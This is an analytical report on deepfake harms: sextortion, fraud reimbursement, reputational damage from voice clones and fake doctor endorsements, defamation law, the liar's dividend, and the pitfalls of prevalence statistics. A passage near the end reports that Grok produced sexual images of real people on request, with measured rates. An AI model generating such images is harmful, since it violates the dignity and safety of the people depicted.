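Extortion can put teenagers in serious danger even if they have no money. In February 2025, a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after blackmailers demanded $3,000 and threatened to share a nude image of him, which his family said was AI-generated.

Threats to release intimate images are common, but the best international survey didn't separate fake images from real ones. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 14.5% of adults surveyed in ten countries had experienced such a threat. The rate was slightly higher for men (15.7%) than for women (13.2%), and LGBTQ+ respondents were about twice as likely as others to have been threatened. Victims most often said a current or former partner had threatened them, and a partner is more likely than a stranger to have real images. The responses date from 2023, before nudification apps were as widely available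 as they are now.

### Whether victims get their money back

A victim's chance of a refund depends more on how and where they paid than on whether the fraudster used a deepfake. Britain's refund scheme covers individuals but not larger companies. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it share the cost. They can deduct £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. In the scheme's first nine months, firms returned nearly 90% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

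Many payments in these frauds aren't eligible for reimbursement. The scheme doesn't cover a grandmother who hands cash to a courier, or anyone who sends cryptocurrency or transfers money abroad. Moratti's payments to the Netherlands would not have qualified even if he had lived in London.

American law offers less protection. It covers individuals when someone else transfers money from their account, but if they were tricked into making the transfer themselves, they generally bear the loss, as companies do. The same distinction applies in the EU. Under the November 2025 agreement, banks would also have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank, but not those deceived by someone impersonating a grandson or film star.

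Those victims have to argue that their bank should have noticed the fraud. Bidard reports in *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks* that Anne is suing two banks, accusing them of failing to question 18 payments whose unusual references mentioned a supposed kidney operation for Pitt. The quality of the fake pictures doesn't affect her claim, because the banks never saw them.

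## Damage to the reputation of people and companies

Anne lost €830,000 to someone posing as Brad Pitt, and strangers then mocked her for believing the impersonator. The mockery was a separate harm. Reputational damage is a change for the worse in what other people believe about someone or how they treat that person. It can cause distress and financial loss, but both can also occur without it. A fake that nobody else has seen can distress someone, and a company can lose millions without its customers hearing about it.

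A deepfake can damage a reputation by showing the victim misbehaving, as when a cloned voice makes racist remarks, or endorsing or announcing something, as when a surgeon's copied face recommends a pill. It can also make victims look careless by fooling them, as when Arup and Fideuram paid impostors. Proving that a recording is fake should help someone shown misbehaving or selling pills, because viewers believed something false. It helps Arup and Fideuram much less, because anyone who thinks less of them for paying impostors already knows about the impostors.

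### A school principal framed with a cloned voice

On 17 January 2024, a recording began to circulate in which a voice that sounded like Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, complained about Black students' test-taking abilities and disparaged Jewish people. One Instagram account that posted it had 261,000 followers. Police interviewed Eiswert the same day. He told them that he had never made the remarks, that he believed someone had used AI, and that he suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien.

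The evidence later supported Eiswert on every point, as Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) recount in *‘Life will never be the same’*. Darien had bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation in Eiswert's office. Someone then added background noise to make the cloned audio more realistic. The clip was sent from Darien's email account to two teachers, and about half an hour later it was on social media. According to Newsday, Eiswert had recently told Darien that the school wouldn't renew his contract, partly because of an allegation that Darien had paid his roommate $1,900 of school money for coaching the girls' soccer team.

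The school system removed Eiswert as principal immediately. Angry callers overwhelmed the front desk, staff felt unsafe, and someone told Eiswert in a message that the world would be better if he were dead. Police officers guarded his house, Fortune (2024) reported. The principals' union said that the clip was an AI fake, but many people went on believing it was real for months, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation.

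Police charged Darien on 25 April, 99 days after the clip appeared. A forensic expert had by then found traces of AI-generated content in it, but police found the searches and files on Darien's phone much later because they needed nine months to unlock it. Few private people could have arranged such an investigation themselves.

Darien's original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict him but doesn't admit guilt. His conviction was therefore for disrupting a school rather than for harming Eiswert. Maryland's lawmakers considered a bill that year against using AI to impersonate people, but didn't pass it. In November 2026 a federal court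 sentenced Darien to 20 years in prison for crimes unrelated to the recording, as WCBM reports in *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

The judge in the deepfake case predicted that a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, although he clearly hadn't made the recording. The damage did not end Eiswert's career, and he now runs a middle school in the same county. He sued the school system in January 2025, alleging that it had refused to correct the record, and later settled on terms that The Banner could not obtain.

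The clip also hurt the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert, although it did not imitate her voice. The speaker addresses a "Kathy", and the public soon concluded that this was Albert. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, she says that people called for her resignation and threatened her online, that she moved to another school to get out of the public eye, and that the top search results for her name still refer to the clip. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, counting only the people depicted in deepfakes would leave out one of the two people this recording harmed most.

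A false quotation can do similar damage without a recording. Fox News reports that in another Maryland case, a jury found a school board liable for defaming a teacher named Engler in an email to parents that attributed a racist remark to him. Engler says the principal who sent it admitted at trial to inventing the quotation. The jury awarded him $518,000, according to FOX 5 DC's *Former Bethesda-Chevy Chase teacher wins $500K settlement after racism allegations*, but he had lost his rowing team and says he is still deep in debt.

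Parents had reason to trust an email from a principal, but they would have had less reason to believe Darien, a subordinate with a grudge, if he had only reported what Eiswert supposedly said in private. The voice clone supplied the evidence he lacked, so it probably caused most of the harm to Eiswert.

### Doctors who recommend remedies

In August 2025 a colleague asked David Taylor-Robinson, who specialises in children's public health at the University of Liverpool, whether he knew that he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of a conference talk so that he seemed to explain "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom of the menopause, and recommend a probiotic. The university complained, and TikTok found no violation. When he and his children complained, TikTok restricted the videos but left them up. It removed the account only after a British fact-checking charity intervened on 24 September,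 according to Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025). By then the most popular video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

Many of the accounts that Full Fact found carried links to one American supplements company. The company pays people who send it customers, but said it had no connection with the accounts. It did not answer when asked whether the links had earned anyone a commission. If sellers pay commission, someone outside the company can make money by copying a doctor's face, and the doctor may never find out who did it.

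Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender identified more than 1,000 deepfake health videos on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. The videos promoted over 40 supplements for complaints such as diabetes, joint pain and poor eyesight.

The view count is a poor measure of the damage to the doctor. Someone who believes the video may think well of Taylor-Robinson and be grateful for his advice. "Exactly what I'm going through," one viewer commented. Taylor-Robinson's standing suffers among colleagues who think he has started selling probiotics, and among buyers who feel cheated. François Marquis, head of intensive care at a Montreal hospital, met a buyer who had been cheated by a fake Marquis, according to 华侨网's *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品* (2026). The man had ordered a remedy, never received it, and walked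 into the intensive care unit to demand his money back. Marquis was relieved that the man had received nothing. Some of the videos sold cancer cures. He said the loss of trust worried him more than the money people lost, and that telling patients to stop their treatment was far more dangerous.

In May 2026 a stranger warned Divya Perumal, a New Zealand eye surgeon, about a Facebook advertisement. It looked like a television interview in which she claimed to have a product that reversed glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. She told the police, the national online safety agency and her professional bodies, but she couldn't report the advertisement to Meta because the form required a post's web address and the advertisement didn't have one, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026). Doctors in Canada have no clear way to get such videos removed either, as Pelley (2026)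 reports in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing*.

These cases show that strangers believe the videos and that doctors spend a lot of time dealing with them. They are weaker evidence that patients lose trust in the real doctors. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, says only that damage to a doctor's reputation "may" happen. A patient who already sees Perumal can ask her about the product, but someone choosing a surgeon for the first time might find the advertisement and choose someone else without Perumal ever knowing.

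### What a defamation claim must prove

Engler could sue successfully because he knew who had sent the email and the school board could pay. In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at least careless about whether it was true, and harmed their reputation. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Someone who makes a deepfake nearly always knows it's false, so this tougher rule mainly protects people who share it believing it's real.

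A recording can count as a false statement even without a caption. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had made up boastful quotations and attributed them to him. The US Supreme Court recognised that an invented quotation can injure the supposed speaker, because it may suggest an attitude that he doesn't hold. The Pikesville recording is a good example of this kind of injury.

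A fake endorsement is harder to fit into defamation law, because most people don't think less of someone for recommending a product. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), a British chocolate company used an amateur golfer's likeness in an advertisement without asking him. The House of Lords held that the advertisement could be defamatory, since readers might conclude that he had taken money and broken the rules for amateurs. Marquis could make the same argument. He says that doctors in Quebec may not sell products directly to the public, so people who believe the videos may conclude that he is breaking the law. An actor whose likeness advertises a harmless vitamin would do better to rely on the right of publicity.

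Since 2014, English defamation law has required victims to show serious harm to their reputation, but they don't have to show that the defendant was careless. For a company, serious harm means serious financial loss. A restaurant could find this loss hard to prove after a fake video of its kitchen, because it can't identify the customers who stayed away.

A victim must first find someone to sue. American courts can order a platform to identify an anonymous user, but many require evidence first. Under a 2009 ruling by Maryland's highest court, a victim must try to notify the user, identify the exact words at issue and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the case against the user's right to speak anonymously. These rules protect an employee who truthfully criticises a powerful boss. A deepfake victim can often satisfy them and still learn only a disposable email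 address or the location of a rented server. Section 230 usually prevents the victim from suing the platform instead, and it also generally protects people who merely repost the clip.

Finding a deepfake's creator can also take longer than the deadline for suing allows. Maryland normally allows one year to sue for defamation. Eiswert, who suspected Darien from the start, sued ten days before the year was up. Albert's lawsuit came more than two years after the clip, so its defamation claim may be too late unless it concerns something more recent.

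A parody label can defeat a defamation claim because defamation requires a statement that a reasonable person would take as fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had published a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother, with small print calling it a parody. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have believed the story, and the Supreme Court rejected his claim for emotional distress. The label isn't enough by itself, since courts consider how a viewer would understand the whole work. A solemn, realistic fake recording of a principal insulting his students would probably still be defamatory with "satire" in tiny letters underneath. But if the label is clear and someone else crops it out, the maker has a good defence and the victim has to pursue the person who cropped it.

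In an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands, described by PsyPost, deepfakes of politicians damaged their reputations even among participants who realised what they were watching. This casts doubt on the law's assumption that a fake does little harm to a person's reputation if viewers know it's fake. Participants who had liked the politician reacted badly, while those who already disliked the politician barely changed their ratings. Among the Americans, watching twice made the damage worse. The reaction was immediate and may fade, and a politician's supporters may not resemble a principal's neighbours. But the results suggest that deepfakes do the most damage to well-liked people, and that a disclaimer which satisfies a court may not fully protect the person depicted.

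### Fakes of executives and false market news

Most documented deepfakes of executives show them giving advice rather than behaving badly. By April 2026, BSE, an Indian stock exchange, had found four fake videos in four months showing its chief executive, Sundararaman Ramamurthy, recommending investments and urging viewers to join private groups, according to the OECD's *BSE Warns of Repeated Deepfake Scams Targeting Investors* (2026). Anyone who believed the videos would think that the head of an exchange was giving share tips. Investors who followed the tips are easier to identify as victims than the exchange.

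Deepfakes can also promote a company's shares without showing anyone who works there. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1154* describes deepfakes of Israel's prime minister, its central bank governor and several celebrities that allegedly encouraged Israelis to buy shares in one small company listed on Nasdaq. In a pump-and-dump scheme like this, fraudsters buy shares, push up the price with false promotion and then sell. The price collapses when the promotion stops. The fall hurts investors, but it can't be used to measure damage to the company's reputation because the earlier price was artificially inflated.

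A more worrying possibility is a deepfake video of a chief executive admitting to fraud or announcing a dangerous fault in a product. There seems to be no well-documented case of such a video moving a company's share price. The closest evidence comes from older hoaxes and one fake image that was not about a company.

| Hoax | What people saw | Largest fall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
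| Emulex, August 2000 | A fake press release about the US technology company's accounts and its chief executive's resignation | About 62% | Ended the day about 6% down |
| White House explosion, April 2013 | A message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account | About 1% across the US market | Recovered within minutes |
| Vinci, November 2016 | A fake press release about the French construction company's accounts | About 18% | Ended the day about 4% down |
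| Pentagon explosion, May 2023 | A picture, apparently AI-generated, on Twitter | About 0.3% across the US market | Recovered within minutes |

The Pentagon picture showed smoke beside a building that resembled the US defence department's headquarters. Accounts with paid verification badges spread it, including one that posed as Bloomberg, and officials soon said there had been no explosion. Fast Company Middle East calls the market's fall and recovery the first time a deepfake directly affected the stock market. The picture didn't show a real person, so it falls outside the definition used here. It harmed no particular company, though investors who sold during those few minutes may have lost a little money.

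The older hoaxes moved prices further even though they were only text. Traders believed the news about the White House because it came from a news agency's own account, and the press releases seemed to come from the companies themselves. A more realistic picture from a source nobody trusts might move prices less. Deepfakes could still make such hoaxes easier by making a false source look genuine, for example by showing a familiar finance chief reading the announcement on camera.

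To estimate how much a hoax moved a share price, economists use an *event study*. They first work out from past data how the company's shares usually move with the market, then use this to predict the day's return. The difference between the actual return and the prediction is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *b* is how strongly it responds when the market does.

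The calculation matters in cases like that of the drug company Eli Lilly. In November 2022, an impostor with a paid verification badge announced on Twitter that the company's insulin was free. The shares fell by about 4% the next day, and many people blamed the message, but health-care shares in general also fell. Suppose Eli Lilly's shares would have fallen by 1.3% anyway, so that the abnormal return was −2.7%. If unrelated news typically moves the shares by 1.5% a day, a fall of that size is unusual but not extraordinary, so one case isn't enough to prove that the hoax caused it. With 50 similar hoaxes, the typical error in the average would shrink to about 0.2%. A real effect of 1% would then stand out, but nobody seems to have 50 well-documented deepfakes of listed companies to analyse.

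General research on misinformation helps only a little. *Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (2024) cites earlier work in which false stories harmed brands, sales and share values. It also repeats a warning that a successful campaign against a company like Apple or Amazon could have an impact of billions of dollars, but that is a forecast about the world's largest companies, not a measured loss. More usefully, it reports that companies can limit the damage by responding promptly, and that employees sometimes spread false stories to put pressure on their employer. Employees are also well placed to record a manager's voice in private, as Darien did.

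### Borrowed names and public embarrassment

The New York gang allegedly posed as lawyers from a large international firm, and the people who deceived Fideuram posed as a partner at A&O Shearman. In both cases the law firm's reputation made the fraud easier. Neither firm sent any money, and each probably learned of the fraud only later, but they may still have to reassure clients, warn them about false calls and explain to a court or the press that their lawyers weren't involved. A client who has read about the fraud may also hesitate when a real partner calls with payment instructions, which is useful to the client but slows the firm's work.

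No published account of these cases shows that a law firm lost a client. That isn't surprising, because most clients can tell an impersonated lawyer from a dishonest one. Smaller businesses are more exposed. If fraudsters use the name of a little-known investment adviser, searching for that name online may bring up mostly warnings about the scam, much as searching for Albert brings up the recording.

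When a company pays an impostor, the information that damages its reputation is true. A private bank's customers might reasonably ask why it sent €95 million on the basis of messages and a telephone call, and even a perfect voice clone does little to excuse the missing checks. Publicity can therefore harm a company even after it recovers the money, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

That silence makes it harder to know whether lasting damage to companies is rare or just rarely studied. The answer probably differs between large and small companies. Thousands of people watch a large listed company's shares, so a deepfake that permanently cut its value by a tenth would be hard to miss. No such case is known, which is reasonable evidence that losses of this size have been uncommon so far. The quick recoveries after earlier hoaxes also suggest this. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence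 that losses of 1% are uncommon, because those would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

For small companies, evidence is lacking mostly because few researchers have looked for it. A family restaurant has no share price, and its owner may not be able to tell whether customers left because of a fake video, a new competitor or the weather. Even for advertising, where companies measure a great deal, *Investigating the influence of deepfakes on social media advertising value* (2025) notes that there is little research on how deepfakes influence consumers. A useful study would track the sales of many small businesses before and after fakes of them appeared, and compare them with sales at similar businesses nearby. It would need to follow them for months, because customers can stay away long after a share price would have recovered.

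### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help guilty people protect their reputations. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that as people learn how convincing fakes can be, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake. They called this benefit the *liar's dividend*. Public education that teaches people to distrust recordings may therefore also make them more likely to believe false denials.

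*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched news reports about real political scandals. Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. These claims either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or tried to rally supporters by accusing the politician's opponents of inventing the story. The researchers compared support for the politician after these claims with support after an apology or no response.

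False claims of both kinds increased support for the politician across party lines when participants had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they were largely ineffective when participants had watched a video. The claims didn't reduce general trust in the media, and in a further experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

The video result is less certain than the text result. About 11,800 people took part in the text experiments and about 3,500 in the video experiments. Other things being equal, this makes the chance error nearly twice as large for video, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) also note that the video experiments included no apology for comparison, and that there were some signs that blaming opponents worked even against video. In their summary for the Brookings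 Institution, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe the weakness of such claims against video as the "current" position. Convincing AI video was still rare when they ran the experiments, and viewers may now find the excuse more plausible.

The experiments compared text and video, and the results for a sound recording like the Pikesville clip could fall anywhere between the two. Eiswert's case also shows that a true denial can fail. He immediately said the recording was fake, but many people believed for months that it was real. If the public had been more willing to accept such denials, he would have suffered less, but so would a principal who really had made the remarks.

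At least one company has tried a similar defence. In 2023 the family of a driver who had died while using Tesla's Autopilot wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements about the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers wouldn't confirm that the recordings were genuine and argued that Musk, like many famous people, was a target for deepfakes. The judge was not persuaded and tentatively ordered him to answer questions under oath.

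The results for politicians may not apply to companies in general. Schiff and colleagues write that "other public figures" might benefit too, but their experiments tested only politicians. A politician can tell loyal voters that the other party is behind a story, while most companies have no such following and no obvious opponent to blame. A listed company that falsely tells investors a recording is fake also risks a fraud case, in which a court can demand the original file or question the people who were present.

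If a hotel dismisses a guest's genuine video of bedbugs as AI-generated, a customer choosing a room that evening can't inspect the file or question the staff. She may believe the hotel, or she may book elsewhere because she loses nothing by avoiding the risk. An experiment could test how customers respond by presenting the same genuine complaint as text, audio and video, then measuring how many people still book after the hotel denies it.

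## How common these harms are, and why counts disagree

*Prevalence* is the share of a stated population affected in a stated period. To measure it, researchers need a unit to count (such as people, images or firms), a population, a period and a way of detecting cases. All four are missing from "Deepfakes rose by 400%" but present in "In 2025, 2% of schoolchildren in one country said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them that year".

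Counts can differ greatly depending on whether they measure victims, images, offences or news stories. Suppose a man makes 500 sexual deepfakes of one colleague and posts them on a forum. A survey would count one victim, if she knows about the images and says so. A sample of the forum would count 500 images. Police would record one offence or none, and a database of news stories would probably not include the case.

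Most published figures come from five kinds of source, which leave out different cases.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | People who say it happened to them | People who don't know about the fake or won't admit to it |
| Samples of online content | Posts, images or videos that researchers can reach | Private chats, closed groups and deleted posts |
| Reports to authorities | Complaints and recorded crimes | Victims who tell nobody |
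| News databases | Events that journalists covered | Ordinary cases |
| Security firms' detections | Attempts that the firm's software flagged | Fakes that fooled the software, and everyone who isn't a customer |

### Surveys of adults

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023, so their results are now a historical baseline. They found that 2.2% of respondents reported being victims of what the survey called deepfake pornography. In total, 1.2% said that someone had made it of them, 1.3% that someone had posted or sent it, and 1.2% that someone had threatened to. The overall rate was highest in Australia, at 3.7%. Because threats count, the 2.2% may include a few people who were threatened with a deepfake that did not exist.

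The survey's definition of a deepfake covered only videos. Respondents who reported a digitally altered sexual image then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. This excluded fake nude photographs, the main product of nudification apps. The question also covered everything since the respondent turned 18, so the 2.2% is not a yearly rate.

In their separate paper on image-based sexual abuse, Umbach and colleagues report that 8.0% of the same respondents said someone had created an altered image showing them nude or in a sexual way, nearly seven times the 1.2% who reported the making of a deepfake video. This wider question covered still images, but it also covered images edited by hand. The share of people depicted in a sexual deepfake as defined here, whether still or video, was probably between the two figures.

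An older survey by Flynn and colleagues, summarised in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), found that an even higher share of respondents, 14.1%, had experienced the creation, sharing or threatened sharing of deepfakes or other digitally altered images. That total wasn't limited to deepfake videos, so the difference between the two surveys doesn't mean that the problem shrank.

In the newest large British survey, from 2025, the consultancy Crest Advisory questioned about 1,700 people for the National Police Chiefs' Council. About 7% said they had been depicted in a sexual or intimate deepfake, more than three times the 2.2% from 2023. Some of that difference probably reflects a real increase, since the tools spread quickly in those two years. But the British survey didn't restrict the question to videos, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the increase.

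Percentages from the same survey can mislead when press reports omit the denominator. Inter Press Service reported that 34% "admitted to creating a sexual or intimate deepfake of someone they knew". Only about one respondent in 20 had made a deepfake of any kind, so the 34% can't be a share of all respondents. It is presumably a share of those who had made one, or around 30 people. The same article also attributes to the survey a 1,780% rise in deepfake abuse between 2019 and 2024. One round of interviews about attitudes can't measure a five-year rise, so that figure must come from another source.

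### Surveys of children

In February 2026, UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed" that someone turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF ran the study with Interpol and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. Interviewers spoke to about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, about 11,000 in all.

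According to a footnote to the statement, the researchers extrapolated from 11,000 interviews to reach the figure of 1.2 million children. They took the share of children in each country who said it had happened to them and applied it to the estimated number of internet users of that age, using United Nations population data. This is a normal way to scale up a survey, but "disclosed" describes only the children interviewed, and probably a couple of hundred of them said yes.

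UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a later report from the same project, gives the results for nine countries. Interviewers asked how often in the past year "someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". The researchers counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

| Country | Share of internet-using children aged 12–17 | Estimated number |
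|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,300 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,000 |
| Brazil | 3.0% | 502,000 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 96,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 180,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,000 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,300 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 200 |

The nine-country total is about 1.1 million children. Brazil and Pakistan account for 70% of it, mainly because they have so many children. Pakistan's estimate is based on about 12 children (1.2% of 1,000 interviews), each representing more than 20,000 others. Sampling error alone gives Pakistan a range of roughly 160,000 to 490,000, and the nine-country total a range of about 850,000 to 1.4 million. The claim of "at least" 1.2 million is therefore too strong, although the true number could be higher because some children won't know about images of themselves.

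UNICEF Innocenti warns against ranking the countries. Children in some countries may find it much easier than children in others to tell an interviewer about sexual abuse, so a higher figure may partly reflect greater openness.

In Pakistan, about 12 children in every 1,000 said that someone had made fake sexual images of them, but only about one in 1,000 said that anyone had shared sexual images of them without permission. The figures may differ because the makers sent the fakes only to the children they depicted, or because some children had a milder edit in mind, such as a classmate's joke.

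In the United States, the child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About 6% said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and about one in eight knew a victim personally. The 6% covers their whole lives rather than one year, which may explain much of the gap from UNICEF's figures. The share who know a victim is a poor guide to prevalence, because 200 pupils may all know the same girl.

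### When one answer in a hundred is wrong

Surveys can easily overcount rare experiences. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have been victims, and the 100 who have (1%) all say yes. If 1% of the other 9,900 also say yes by mistake, they add 99 false cases. The survey then counts 199 people as victims, or about 2%, though about half of them aren't.

The general formula is:

reported prevalence = (p × s) + ((1 − p) × f)

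Here *p* is the true prevalence, *s* is the share of victims who answer yes, and *f* is the share of everyone else who answer yes.

When *p* is small, errors in the two directions don't cancel out. If half of the 100 victims don't know about the deepfake or keep quiet, the survey misses 50 true cases but still counts 99 false ones. Its estimate is 1.5%, which is still higher than the true 1%. If 10% of the population were victims and all of them answered yes, only about one yes in 12 would be false at the same rate of mistakes.

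Nobody seems to have measured *f* for surveys about deepfakes. Some respondents misread a question or click at random, and others may count a friend's prank with a face filter. If *f* was 1% in the ten-country survey and every victim answered yes, the true rate was about 1.2%, compared with the reported 2.2%. The published confidence interval, 1.8% to 2.6%, doesn't account for false yes answers because it reflects only chance variation in who took part.

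The real error may have been smaller. YouGov, which ran the survey, removed bots and people who answered too fast, and the follow-up questions about videos probably screened out more careless answers. The 8.0% figure came from a single question, so false answers could have inflated it more. A future survey could check this by asking everyone who says yes what the image showed and how they found out about it.

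Careless answers may also help explain why more men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) in the 2023 survey said that someone had created an altered sexual image of them, even though about four in five people in the Grok images appeared to be women. Part of the difference is that a survey counts a woman once, however many images show her. Men who had experienced any kind of image-based abuse were also more likely than women to say that they were fine with it or found it funny, so their reports may include more pranks. Women may also be less likely to know that such images of them exist.

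A victim normally finds out only if somebody tells her, sends her the image or posts it where people she knows will see it. The maker may keep it on his phone, or upload it without her name to a forum she has never heard of, where a search for her name won't find it. No survey can count the cases that victims don't know about, and nobody knows how many there are.

By contrast, people who lose money to a fake voice know about the loss but not about the deepfake. In 2023 the security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries, and 10% said they had personally experienced an AI voice scam. Respondents who got a strange call from a "grandson" could only guess whether the voice was software or an actor, and by then they had heard enough in the news to have a reason to guess software. The 10% is better evidence of how many people suspect AI than of how many callers used it. There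 isn't even a weak estimate like this for identity theft with a copied face, because people rarely see the recordings that thieves make with their faces.

### Samples of online content

Researchers can avoid relying on victims' knowledge by sampling what people post. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) studied politics rather than private harm, but their count is clearly defined. They collected 187,778 image posts about the election from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, leaving out reposts and, on X, accounts with fewer than 100 followers. Detection software flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. The share was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

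The researchers checked 1,220 images from the same posts by hand, then tested the software on them. It correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. They conclude that the software labels more fakes as real than real images as fake, so the true share of fakes is probably a little above 5.9%.

This can be checked with the survey formula, using 77.9% for *s* and 0.8% for *f*. A true share of 6.6% would produce a reported share of 5.9%, so the researchers are right about the total. But for Bluesky, the reported share of 2.2% implies a true share of about 1.8%. Fakes were so rare there that the software mislabelled more real images than fakes, and more than a third of the images it flagged were probably real. With these error rates, the software overstates the share of fakes whenever the true share is below about 3.5%. The correction is uncertain because the 0.8% is based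 on only about eight mistakes.

Sexual deepfakes are likely to be a much smaller share of posts on a general social network. If one image in 1,000 there is a deepfake, this software would flag about ten real images for every deepfake it found.

The Canadian figures also depend on whether one counts posts or views. Flagged images made up 7.9% of the sampled posts on X but received 0.5% of the views. Images the researchers considered politically harmful received 0.1%. Those that imitated real news photographs were less common but drew more views than most other political fakes.

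The study uses "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including cartoons and edited logos. Nearly half of the images it flagged were harmless political illustrations or had nothing to do with politics. The share that realistically showed a real person doing something they hadn't done must therefore be well below 5.9%.

In the study of Grok, the measured rate of sexual images depends heavily on the denominator. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* confirmed 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced a sexual image on request.

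| Divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| 50,041 conversations with an available Grok image | 3.05% |
| 2,039,067 public conversations collected | 0.07% |

Both percentages are correct, so X could quote 0.07% and a campaigner 3.05% without lying. The higher figure measures how often Grok's image feature produced abuse, which is what a regulator judging that feature needs to know. The lower figure covers public use of Grok as a whole, most of which was text. The researchers also report that the users behind these requests were 4.2% of everyone who had asked for an image.

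The 3.05% leaves out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared. Users or X may have deleted some of these images because they were abusive. In the extreme case that all the missing images were abusive, the share would rise to 5.8%.

Even trained people don't always agree on what to count. Three of the researchers independently labelled 200 of the conversations, and their agreement was about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person and whether an edit had made it intimate.

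### The claim that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic

A September 2019 report by Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic, most of them on websites devoted to such material. In 2023 the website Home Security Heroes found 95,820 videos and put the share at 98%.

The 96% figure was a reasonable description of the videos that Deeptrace found, but not of all deepfakes, because the company didn't count still images or voice clones and couldn't see private messages. Its method was also more likely to pick up pornography than fraud. Sites that advertise deepfake pornography are easy to find and their videos are easy to count, while fraudulent videos are harder to identify because fraudsters don't label them as fakes.

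The figure is also seven years old, and millions of people have since used ordinary apps to make videos of politicians, celebrities and friends. The number of sexual deepfakes has almost certainly grown a lot, but their share of the total may well have fallen. No one has taken a sample that could settle this, and it would be hard to take one that included private messages.

### Reports to authorities

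Police figures leave out almost all the cases that victims don't report. In UNICEF Innocenti's surveys in 21 countries, children told nobody in more than four in ten cases of online sexual abuse, and fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. The surveys cover several kinds of abuse, so the rate for deepfakes alone may differ. Adults seem more willing to report abuse. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims of image-based sexual abuse had told no one and 38.8% had reported it, though reporting includes asking a website to take an image down.

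If children report one case in 100 one year and two in 100 the next, the police will record twice as many cases even if the abuse hasn't increased. A publicised trial or a better complaints form could increase reporting in this way. A new law can raise the count even more. In England and Wales, making a sexual deepfake of an adult became a specific offence only in February 2026, so the number of recorded offences will rise from zero even if the number of images falls.

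A count of reports may not measure what its name suggests. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse images in the United States, received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Most of them came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data gathered to train AI models. Because those reports weren't about images an AI model had produced, the increase doesn't show a similar rise in synthetic images.

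### News databases

Some of the steepest growth figures come from databases of deepfake incidents reported in the news. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, used the AI Incident Database to count 64 incidents from 2017 to 2023, 150 in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025.

An incident in such a database is roughly an event that a journalist wrote about and a database editor logged. The Pikesville recording counts as one incident, and a Telegram group with hundreds of victims might too. Journalists also favour stories that are new or involve someone famous. The first expulsion of a pupil over a fake nude image of a classmate is national news, but the local paper may not report the fiftieth. Coverage can therefore fall while the abuse spreads, or rise because an election or a new law has interested news editors.

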